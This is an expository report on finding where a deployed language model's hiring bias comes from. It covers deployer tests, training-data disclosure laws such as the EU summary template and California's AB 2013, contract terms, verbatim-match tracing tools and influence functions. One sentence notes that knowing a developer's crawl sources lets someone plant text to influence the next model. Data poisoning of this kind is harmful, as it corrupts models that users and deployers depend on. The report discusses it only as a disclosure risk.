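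A removal test can find only the effects that its test cases can show. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added to a coding tool in April 2026, that limited the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Two earlier changes had affected different users at different times, so the three together looked like a general decline. This was a fault in quality, not a bias, but an employer that replaces its prompt, hiring guide and model in the same month would have the same trouble finding a cause.

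### What a deployer can test without the weights

The hypothetical employer can run every test in the first table through the vendor's ordinary service except the one for a fine-tuned version, because it doesn't have such a version. It should mix runs of the different configurations in random order over the same few hours. If it ran the full system in March and the version without documents in April, an unannounced change by the vendor could look like an effect of the documents.

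Swapping the model is the least precise of these tests, because another vendor's service differs in its weights, hidden instructions and filters. If the gap disappears, the employer knows that the original service contributed to it, but not which part.

If the employer could download the weights, it could also intervene inside the model. Karvonen and Marks did this with four open models. They recorded the models' activations, which are the numbers a model calculates while it reads, and found one direction in which these differed between Black and White candidates and another in which they differed between women and men. They then set every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, which is strong evidence that the models had been using an internal representation of race and gender.

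Neither kind of access reveals the rewards or training examples that shaped a model's behavior. The employer's best option for investigating the remaining 1.5-point gap is to repeat the most stripped-down run with more applications. If the gap persists, the employer can send the developer pairs of fictitious applications that reproduce it.

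## What developers disclose about their training data

If the last 1.5 points of the invented employer's gap come from the model it rents, the cause is in the text, demonstrations and rewards used to train that model, which the employer cannot examine. It can only read what the developer has published and ask for more. Developers publish a good deal about their models' capabilities and safety tests, but much less about their training data.

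### Datasheets, cards and provenance records

A datasheet explains why a dataset's creators built it, what it contains, and how they collected and cleaned the data. A model card briefly describes a model's intended uses, known limits and test results. A system card is usually longer and covers a product as the developer releases it, including its safeguards. A provenance record lists where each document in the training data came from and how the developer processed it.

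These documents rarely contain what an investigator would need to locate a bias:

| Document | Usual contents | What would help locate a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Purpose, sources and cleaning of a dataset | How often each group appears, and in which occupations; what the filters removed; the instructions that human labellers followed |
| Model card | Intended uses, limits, benchmark scores | Paired-test results by group, both before and after post-training |
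| System card | Safety tests and safeguards | The developer's own system prompt, its filters and the aims of its rewards |
| Provenance record | Origin and processing of the data | An identifier and stored copy of each document, with the training stages that used it |

Test results from before and after post-training would probably help the employer most, and they would take little work to produce. Suppose the developer ran the employer's pairs of applications on its base model and found no gap, then found a gap of 1.5 points after post-training. The search for the cause could then start with the demonstrations, preferences and rewards, which are far easier to go through than trillions of tokens of web text. A base model follows instructions poorly, so the developer would have to compare the probabilities of "interview" and "reject" instead of asking for a recommendation. It could report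 the result without publishing any training documents.

Hohensinner and colleagues see a similar use for provenance records, which could help show whether a bias came from the data or the training procedure. They also point out two obstacles. Datasets change over time and earlier versions can disappear, so a record without stored copies may refer to data that is no longer available. Many developers also train on text generated by another company's model, which adds more unknown sources.

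### The EU's summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This duty has applied to both open and closed models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary, which covers every stage from pre-training to post-training but not documents that a system retrieves while in use.

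| Kind of data | What the provider must give | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with links where available; a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Crawled websites | Crawlers, collection dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Individual pages and all other domains |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for what type of content (text, images and so on) | Licensors and titles |
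| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| User data | Whether it used conversations or data from its other services, and which services | Amounts and examples |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | The generated text |

Smaller companies may list fewer domains: the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower.

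A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. If a provider used 15 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold would be 450 billion tokens, so the provider could describe a dataset of 400 billion tokens without naming it. Providers report total size as one of three ranges, and the middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They don't have to reveal the mix of sources. A reader might therefore learn that a provider crawled a recruitment site, but not how many pages it took.

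One stated aim of the summary is to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is and guard against discrimination, but the template does little to support this. Providers must describe the languages in the data, but they need to give demographic characteristics only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to describe. The template has fields for synthetic data and human feedback but none for what the developer rewarded, so the reward behind OpenAI's goblins would not have appeared in such a summary.

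For a new model, the summary is due when the model goes on the market. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave gaps if they justify them. The Commission scheduled its AI Office to start enforcing the duty on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July 2026 postponement for high-risk systems did not apply to this duty. The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the template correctly, but it will not investigate whether the provider used a particular work.

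### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the training data for any generative AI system they build or substantially modify for public use. The first summaries were due on 1 January 2026, and the law covers systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve required topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material, how it was cleaned, when it was collected and whether synthetic data was used. The statute, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, counts testing, validating and fine-tuning as training, so developers can't limit the summary to pre-training data.

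The law does not define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. According to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, it is unclear whether a phrase like "a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough. The law also specifies no penalties and has no exemption for trade secrets. The state would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

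xAI sued in December 2025, three days before the deadline. It argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which the state would have to show a compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it. It also calls the law too vague, and argues that forced disclosure of trade secrets would be an unconstitutional taking of property. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which the state can require more easily, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

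A federal judge refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that the judge thought xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a fair question given that the law lists twelve open-ended topics. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so the disclosure duty still applies. Even if xAI wins this appeal, the relief will be temporary, because the courts have not yet decided the constitutional claims.

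California also defends the law as a way for people to assess where a system's biases might come from. That is optimistic, since none of the twelve topics concerns how the data represents groups of people.

### What the published summaries reveal

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for EU summaries of training content and found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They searched more than six months before enforcement was scheduled to start, so their results are a poor guide to what those companies publish now. They did find four summaries for smaller or more open models, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and scored all five against 242 criteria.

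The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Its developers had filled in every field and marked the ones that did not apply. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. One answer about the use of public data read: "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information." The document had no section on user data. However, Microsoft had not labelled it as its EU summary, and Phi-4 is old enough to fall under the 2027 deadline.

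A buyer may learn little about the data even from a summary with a high score. Bria AI got an A for usefulness with a summary for an image model trained only on licensed material, for which the template requires very little. Bielik, a Polish model, is a further-trained version of a Mistral model, and a company that modifies a model has to describe only the data it added. Bielik's summary describes added Polish and EU legal texts and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. There was no summary from Mistral, so a reader could learn nothing about the data that probably shaped most of the model's behaviour. An employer that buys a specialized hiring model built on another company's model could face the same problem.

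OpenAI and xAI have published summaries under California's AB 2013. As Popular AI describes it, OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary lists similarly broad groups. If the invented employer's gap had appeared when it moved from one OpenAI model to the next, OpenAI's summary could not help explain the gap, because it does not separate the two models' data. The law firm ECJ says that a single summary of all datasets arguably conflicts with the law's text and purpose, but no court has ruled on that.

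The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, also found that training data was among the subjects on which companies were most secretive. The thirteen companies it scored averaged about 40 points out of 100. The average was 58 in the previous edition, from May 2024, but the researchers had since changed both the criteria and the list of companies, so not all of the fall reflects greater secrecy. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, while IBM scored 95, which suggests that a commercial developer can be open.

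A few developers go much further and release the data itself. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models, along with versions of the models saved during training. An investigator who found a bias in OLMo could search the data for related text and use the saved versions to check at which stage of training the bias appeared. K2-Horizon's developers have released their data too. Findings about either model would apply only to that model. The invented employer's model learned from a different collection, so a pattern in OLMo's data would give the employer only a hypothesis to raise with the model's developer.

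### How much should developers disclose?

Developers object mainly that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI described its datasets in court as "valuable precisely because they are not public". It later argued that even a partial account could show rivals what to collect. California's legislature accepted part of this argument. ECJ notes that an earlier draft of AB 2013 required a description of each dataset, and that legislators softened this requirement because a developer's selection of datasets might itself be proprietary.

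CAIDP, a campaign group, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works that it took from other people. The objection has moral force, but it does not answer the commercial point that a selection of public material, like a customer list, can be valuable even if its owner created none of it.

Publishing the training text would also spread the personal data in it and could infringe copyright. Even a list of sources gives copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit, which is a risk for developers but also one of the purposes of the EU summary. Someone who knows which websites a developer collects text from could also plant text on them to influence the next model.

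One argument for disclosure is that it lets outsiders check a developer's claims. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief arguing that large technology companies control access to information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. OpenAI's account of the goblins, for example, is detailed and plausible, but outsiders cannot test it because they don't have the rewards or the training examples.

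These objections apply to some kinds of information much more than others. The exact mix of sources is a commercial secret, and disclosing the raw text raises privacy and copyright problems. Paired-test results from each stage of training would reveal neither the mix nor the text, and they would be more useful for locating a bias than a list of a million web domains. Neither the EU template nor AB 2013 requires these results, so a deployer that wants them has to negotiate with the developer.

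### What a buyer can put into a contract

The US government has started using its purchasing power in this way. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into purchasing rules, and agencies had to update their policies by 11 March 2026. The rules lapse in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise.

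At a minimum, agencies must request an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources for users; and a way to report outputs that break the two principles. For some uses, they may also ask about training, system prompts and the results of bias tests. Where practicable, they should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. A vendor could probably meet the minimum with documents it already publishes.

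The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause that is useful to other buyers. The order is about political bias, but the clause also requires tests for demographic bias, including paired prompts where feasible. The contractor must correct material bias that the government identifies, at no extra cost. It must also give advance written notice of material changes to the model, the safety policies or the sources of training data. For training data, this applies only "to the extent known and disclosable", which leaves the contractor a lot of room not to report changes.

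The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, issued its own clause ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends its structure to private buyers because it combines notice of a model change with access to the successor and tests that the buyer runs. The invented employer would learn from notice alone when its model will disappear, but it would need access to both versions at once to run its paired test on each and find out whether the gap is about to grow.

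A buyer concerned about bias could put these questions to a vendor before signing:

- Which changes will you announce, and how long in advance? The answer should cover filters, hidden instructions and request routing as well as new weights.
- How long can we test a new version while the old one still runs?
- Which tests for differences between groups have you run, at which stages of training, and can we see the results?
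- If we send you paired cases that reproduce a gap, will you run them on the base model and on earlier versions, and how soon will you report back?
- Will you search the training data and the reward records for a suspected cause, and who pays for the work?
- How long do you keep old weights, datasets and reward records? An investigation may begin after the model has left the market.
- If you cannot show us the material, can an independent auditor examine it in confidence?
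- What can we do if you don't cooperate? The Energy Department can withhold payment, suspend individual functions or end the contract.

A small employer lacks the government's bargaining power and will probably get a standard contract with few of these terms. It may do better by asking several vendors the same questions and choosing partly on the answers. It should also ask whether the vendor trained the model. The Office of Management and Budget warns agencies that a reseller can often provide only what the original developer is willing to share, so a reseller's promise to investigate is of little use unless its contract with the developer contains the same promise. The Energy Department deals with this by requiring contractors to include its clause in subcontracts at every level.

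## Searching training data for matching text

One way to trace an output to training data is to look for verbatim matches, stretches of output that appear word for word in the data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system to search all of a model's multi-trillion-token training data while the user waits. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) runs the system on its chat site for its OLMo models.

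The user clicks a button under an answer, and a few seconds later the site highlights phrases and lists training documents that contain them. Unlike retrieval, OLMoTrace searches only after the answer is finished, so it does not affect the wording.

### From an answer to a list of documents

The search has five steps:

1. Find the longest matching spans. The software splits the answer into tokens and looks for every span that occurs at least once in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A span may not run past the end of a sentence or line, or start or stop in the middle of a word.
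2. Keep the rare ones. The software multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data. Three tokens that each make up a thousandth of the data give 0.001³, or one in a billion. A low product means that the span is long, unusual or both. The software keeps the lowest-scoring spans, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch documents. For each remaining span, it retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more.
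4. Merge. It joins overlapping spans into one highlight and combines extracts from the same document.
5. Rank. It sorts the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards words shared with the user's request and the answer, especially rare words.

In the second step, Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans, but this retrieved less relevant documents because a long run of common words can appear in unrelated texts.

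### An index of text endings

Reading trillions of tokens for each answer would take far too long, so the software prepares an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that runs from that position to the end. Suppose the training data consisted of one sentence, "the nurse called the doctor". Its five endings, in alphabetical order, are:

| Place in index | Ending | Starts at word |
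|---|---|---|
| 1 | called the doctor | 3 |
| 2 | doctor | 5 |
| 3 | nurse called the doctor | 2 |
| 4 | the doctor | 4 |
| 5 | the nurse called the doctor | 1 |

Suppose a model writes "the nurse called a taxi". That sentence is not in the index, but it would fall between places 4 and 5. Because the list is sorted, the ending that shares the most opening words with it must be at one of those two places. The ending at place 4 shares one word and the ending at place 5 shares three, so the longest match starting from the sentence's first word is "the nurse called".

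The software repeats the lookup from each later word. Starting from "nurse", it finds "nurse called", which it drops because the phrase lies inside the match it already has. It drops "called" for the same reason, and finds no match for "a" or "taxi".

Each lookup is quick because the software can check the middle of the list, discard the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeat. Searching a list of 500 billion endings takes about 39 halvings.

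A 450-token answer contains about 100,000 possible spans. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an account by OLMoTrace's technical lead, estimates that checking them all would take 97 million disk reads and about 20 minutes. The neighbour trick needs only one search per starting position, 450 in all, and the software can run these searches in parallel.

The search covered all the training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, from pre-training through post-training, which comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 conversations, it took an average of 4.46 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

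### What a match is worth

A fast search can still return useless documents. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the documents for relevance from 0 to 3, after checking that its ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five 1.50. These averages may be slightly too high, because the team had used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the system. They also measure only whether a document is on the same topic, not whether it shaped the answer.

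*Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* points out that if a model says Celine Dion "has been involved in philanthropy", the matching document may be about someone else. Ranking is meant to move such documents down the list, but it can't help when the search finds nothing more relevant. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked Ai2's newer model for a conference biography of himself, and it wrongly said that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. One of the matches was "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a document about a man named Matt Hall. None of the documents Willison saw related to him or explained the errors.

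The tool did much better with another false statement. OLMo 2 13B gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pre-training data stopped in December 2022. Liu (2025), in *Going beyond open data*, reports that the search found the August date in post-training examples. Those examples are a plausible cause of the error, and Ai2 then removed statements about knowledge cutoffs from the 32B model's post-training data. But Liu does not report whether the 32B model stopped making the false claim, which would have tested that explanation.

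Liu and colleagues warn that the matching documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect on the LM output", and that they are not citations or supporting evidence either. Ai2 was less careful in its publicity, *Olmo 3* (2025), which told users that the tool lets them see "not only what the model is doing, but why". The warning is the better guide, because a model may have learned a fact from many differently worded pages and happened to phrase it like another page.

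### Which models can people search?

OLMoTrace launched in April 2025 with support for three models, two sizes of OLMo 2 and the smaller OLMoE. It has worked with Olmo 3 since that model's release in November 2025. Ai2 added Olmo 3.1 to the same chat site in December, but its announcement does not mention tracing.

A researcher who wants to check thousands of outputs needs direct access to an index. OLMoTrace runs on the infini-gram search engine. The public list in infini-gram's documentation, *API Endpoint*, includes indexes for OLMo 2 and OLMoE but none for Olmo 3.

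The method would work on any model whose developer has the full training data, so a company with a closed model could use it internally. Outsiders can at best search text that the company probably used. Most pre-training datasets draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* puts the cost of storing a suffix array for the whole archive at $560,000 a month. A compressed index takes up to 27 times less space, and its developers have used it to make 46 terabytes of text searchable, including three months of Common Crawl. Finding a phrase in that text does not prove that a particular closed model was trained on it.

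### Matches in moral judgments

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to judgments, which are closer to hiring recommendations than a biography is. They gave OLMo 2 32B moral dilemmas and had it write out its reasoning, an explanation and a decision. In 26,382 English responses, about 3.1% of the tokens overlapped with the matches the software kept. Of the matched text, about 86% was in the reasoning, 12% in the explanation and 1% in the decision. Right and wrong answers overlapped equally with the training data.

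Farid and colleagues take this as evidence that the model generalizes from many texts instead of repeating memorized verdicts. They may be right, but the 1% is weak support. A decision can be as short as a single digit, which leaves almost nothing to match, and the second step of the search discards short, common spans anyway. The training data could have determined every verdict without leaving a match in the decision. The 3.1% is also low because the software had already discarded most of the ordinary phrases it found. Some of the matches it kept were only wording repeated from the question or formatting such as "Step 1:".

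The study also found that, on dilemmas people had judged in their own languages, the 13 models tested agreed with those people far more in English than in Hindi, with average scores of 0.75 and 0.32 out of 1. The matches for OLMo 2 were sparse in both languages and don't explain the difference.

### When the wording changes

Exact matching can also miss text that a model has adapted. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested this with code, where a model can copy a function and change only the names in it. They cut fragments from known files, replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, and measured how well several methods found the original among 100,000 snippets. A method scored 1 for ranking the right file first, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on.

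With 60-token fragments, OLMoTrace averaged 44.3% of the maximum score, while the researchers' method averaged 89.6%. OLMoTrace scored lower because each renamed word splits a match in two, and the short pieces that remain occur in many files. Seven-token fragments rarely contain a renamed word, and on those OLMoTrace averaged 26.1% and the researchers' method 10.5%.

The rival method first uses a small neural network to pick the 100 most similar files, then compares them using fingerprints, which are hashes of short overlapping pieces of code. Renaming a word changes only a few fingerprints. The comparison with OLMoTrace seems to favour the rival method somewhat, because the rival's average includes unaltered fragments while OLMoTrace's covers only altered ones. This is unlikely to explain the 45-point gap, since the rival's average fell by only 4 points when the researchers raised the share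 of renamed words from 10% to 60%.

A search for matching text can also miss prose that the model has paraphrased. A model that writes "most nursing staff are female" may have learned it from pages that say "nurses are usually women", but the two phrases share only the word "are".

### SimpleTrace

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, needed to check 200,000 outputs and found that Ai2 had not published the full code for OLMoTrace. They rebuilt it from the paper and then wrote an open-source variant, SimpleTrace, with several changes:

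- It processes outputs in large batches. On Olmo 3's pre-training data, it traced 64 passages in 7.4 seconds, against 141 seconds for the rebuilt OLMoTrace.
- Spans may continue past the end of a sentence or line, which keeps code and lists in one piece.
- It merges two overlapping spans only if the combined text also occurs in the training data. OLMoTrace can highlight a long passage that no document contains as a whole.
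- It looks up the entire output, to catch complete copies.
- It picks documents with a fixed random seed, so a second run gives the same list.

The index for Olmo 3's pre-training data is 52 terabytes and took at least 60,000 hours of processor time to build. A large developer can afford that much storage and computing, but most auditors can't.

SimpleTrace still misses paraphrases. It also shows how easily short matches arise by chance. Barmina and colleagues found that sentences absent from the training data still shared spans of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, and 49 tokens at most. They therefore counted a match as long only if it had at least 50 tokens. When they prompted three base models with everyday sentences, fewer than 1% of the outputs contained a long match. With no prompt, 41.4% of Olmo 3's outputs did, and most of the long matches they inspected were programming exercises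 and other code. The study covered only models without post-training, so chat models may behave differently.

An organization should not present such a result as proof of compliance. Barmina and colleagues say that their scores do not correspond to any threshold in the GDPR, the AI Act or copyright law.

### Questions that matching can answer

Matching works best when the problem lies in particular words:

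| Question | What to search for | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model copy this passage? | The whole passage, then its longest parts | The text was in the training data; chance becomes less plausible as the match gets longer |
| Where could this false claim come from? | The claim as the model worded it | Documents that repeat it, as candidates for a test |
| Is this quotation genuine? | The quoted words | Where they appear and in what context, if the source is reliable |
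| Did the model see this slur in training? | The word and its spelling variants | How often it occurs and in what kind of text |
| Why does one group get lower scores? | No particular phrase | Nothing about the cause |

For slurs and stereotypes, counting can be more useful than tracing one answer. infini-gram can count how often two phrases occur within 100 tokens of each other, so an investigator could compare "nurse" near "she" with "nurse" near "he". The counts are unreliable for very common words, because the software estimates from a random sample of documents when a word has more than 50,000 matches. According to its documentation, a pair as ordinary as "birds" and "oil" may return a count of zero. Even an accurate count would show only that the data contains an association, which the model may or may not have learned.

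When a model gives one group lower scores, there is no distinctive passage to search for. If the invented employer's assistant writes "reject" under a woman's name and "interview" under a man's, both words appear in many training documents, and finding those documents would not explain why the name changed the choice. The developer would need to estimate how the choice would change if particular examples had been missing from the training data.

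## Estimating the influence of training examples

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if its developer removed one training example and trained the model again. The output doesn't have to share a phrase with the training data, so the method can apply to a choice between "interview" and "reject". Retraining would measure the change directly, but doing so for every document in OLMo 2's training data would take 3.2 billion training runs. An influence function replaces those runs with a calculation on the finished model.

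### The formula

The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it like this:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and q is the query, the output under investigation. L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability.

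- **∇L(z), the training gradient,** has one number for each of the model's weights. Each number gives the change in the loss on the training example if that weight rose slightly, so together they show which way the example pulls the weights.
- **H⁻¹ is the inverse of the curvature matrix,** also called the Hessian. The other examples hold the weights in place, more firmly in some directions than in others. The inverse converts the example's pull into a distance.
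- **∇L(q), the query gradient,** converts that movement of the weights into a change in the loss on the query.

Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives an estimate of how much the query's loss would rise if the example were removed. A positive score means the example supported the output. Some papers reverse the sign, which matters when comparing two tools.

A model with a single weight, θ, shows how the estimate works. It always predicts θ, and its training data is 2, 4, 6 and 12. If the loss on each example x is ½(θ − x)², the best value of θ is the mean, 6. Removing 12 lowers the mean to 4, a shift of −2.

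The influence function estimates the shift without recalculating the mean. The training gradient for 12 is 6 − 12 = −6, the curvature is 1, and there are four examples:

estimated shift = ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

| Example removed | New mean | Actual shift | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.33 | +1.33 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 6.67 | +0.67 | +0.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | −2 | −1.5 |

Every estimate is three-quarters of the true shift because the formula calculates the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight in the average, then extends that effect in a straight line to full removal. The ranking is still correct, and with a million examples the error would be one part in a million.

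Now suppose the query is how well the model predicts the number 10. The query gradient is 6 − 10 = −4, so the estimated change in loss is −4 × −1.5 = 6. The loss actually rises by 10, from 8 to 18. The estimate is too low, but it correctly shows that the 12 helped the model predict 10.

### Approximations for large models

The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 100 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, the matrix would have 10¹⁶ entries and take up about 40 petabytes at four bytes each. Practical methods therefore replace the matrix with something smaller. Most also compress the gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix, which shortens each one to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving how similar any two are.

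| Method | What replaces the curvature matrix | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing; it compares the two gradients directly | Ignores how firmly other examples hold the weights |
| TRAK | A small matrix calculated from compressed gradients | May need several trained models |
| TrackStar | A small matrix calculated from the compressed gradients of both training examples and queries | Only loosely follows the true curvature |
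| K-FAC and EK-FAC | Two smaller matrices for each layer of the model | Need one or two extra passes over the training data |

In the example with the mean, gradient similarity gives the same answer as the full formula because the curvature is 1. In a real model, the curvature of the loss varies by direction, so two examples with gradients of the same size can move the weights by very different distances.

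Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from the model's output instead of the training examples. They train one copy of the finished model to make that output slightly more likely and another to make it slightly less likely, then measure how differently the two copies predict each training text. This avoids calculating a gradient for every training example. But it assumes that influence is roughly mutual, so that if training on the output changes how well the model predicts a text, training on that text would have a similar effect on the output. Each new query also requires running all the training texts through two altered models.

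### Assumptions that language models break

The formula assumes that training stopped at a minimum, where the loss rises in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate this assumption. Their loss often has flat or downward-curving directions, and developers rarely train until it stops falling. If a direction is perfectly flat, its curvature is zero and the matrix has no inverse. The usual fixes, such as adding a little curvature in every direction, make the calculation possible, but the result no longer estimates the effect of removal and retraining.

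The formula also assumes a single loss over a single dataset, but a chat model goes through several stages of training with different objectives. K2-Horizon's developers merged five sets of weights during this process, which the formula does not represent.

Chance is another problem, because two training runs on identical data can produce different models. In *f-INE* (2025), Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, then retrained it after changing the order of two examples. Standard methods gave one of those examples a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Removing one document among billions could easily change a model less than retraining it on the same data would.

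### One document among many

Suppose that n documents state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and that a simple model names Warsaw as her birthplace with probability n/(n + 1). With 50 documents, the probability is 98.04%. Removing one lowers it only to 98.00%, because the other 49 still contain the fact. The effects of removing each document on its own add up to about 2 percentage points, but removing all 50 together would lower the probability from 98% to zero. If only one document had stated the fact, removing it would have lowered the probability from 50% to zero.

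A low influence score can mean that a document is irrelevant or that the training data contains many similar documents. A better approximation would not distinguish these cases, because removing one document has little effect when similar ones remain. To measure their influence, a developer has to score or remove similar documents as a group.

Berdoz and colleagues found a sign of this difference between facts and style. They trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia abstracts and on old books, then gave each model one more update on the passages their method ranked highest for an output. For the Wikipedia model, the top passage alone changed the output's probability by an average of 134%, and the top 20 together changed it by 77%. For the book model, the figures were 98% and 471%. They conclude that stylistic influence is usually spread over many passages. A model's habit of describing women's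 careers less favourably is probably closer to a style than to a fact.

### Tests with invented facts

To test an attribution method, a researcher has to know which documents the model learned something from. So that they would know, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented the knowledge for CATT, their benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on documents about made-up functions that always return the same value and made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. They then asked questions in a format absent from the documents and used recall to measure how well each method ranked the right documents. If the model learned a fact from 50 documents, recall is the share of those documents in the method's top 50.

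With one document per function, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 documents, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. TRAK's recall also dropped almost to zero when the researchers added documents that imitated the questions but described irrelevant functions. The other gradient methods' recall never exceeded 0.35 on functions, and no gradient method exceeded 0.32 on sorting rules. BM25, the search formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, did well throughout because each fact came with distinctive words.

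It would be natural to blame the fall on documents substituting for one another, as in the Marie Curie example. Yu and colleagues instead blame the way the methods score a document. The score averages over all the tokens, though only a few of them state the fact. The usual loss also shrinks the gradient of any token that the model has learned to predict confidently:

gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of log-odds loss

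Here p is the probability the model gives the correct token. The factor is 0.5 when p is 50% but 0.01 when p is 99%, so a well-learned token can count for a fiftieth as much as an uncertain one, even if the well-learned token is the one that states the fact.

The researchers switched to the log-odds loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test of gradient similarity, with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents added, recall was 0.01 without either change. Counting only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

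A method could find the right documents by recognizing their wording without measuring their effect on the model. Yu and colleagues therefore used a separate benchmark of factual questions, where they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Removing the largest number of documents lowered accuracy by 8% when TRAK ranked them with its original scores and by 40% when it used the new loss. For EK-FAC, the new loss and top-token selection together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Selecting top tokens mattered much less here, changing the result by at most six points in either direction.

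A developer investigating a real bias would have no answer key for deciding how many tokens to count. The tests also used fine-tuning and one-token answers. A choice between "interview" and "reject" nearly fits that format, but a written summary of an applicant does not.

### Retraining without the relevant text

Sindlinger and colleagues at the IT University of Copenhagen tested influence functions on pre-training. They trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences had probably taught it, so a good method should rank them highly. The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

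Removal clearly reduced accuracy on grammar. One test used words that normally need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". The largest model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of pairs before the removal and 54% after it, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also fell to about chance or below for two of the other three patterns. The exception was sentences such as "There are few cars", a pattern that is easy to learn and that the filter probably missed in places.

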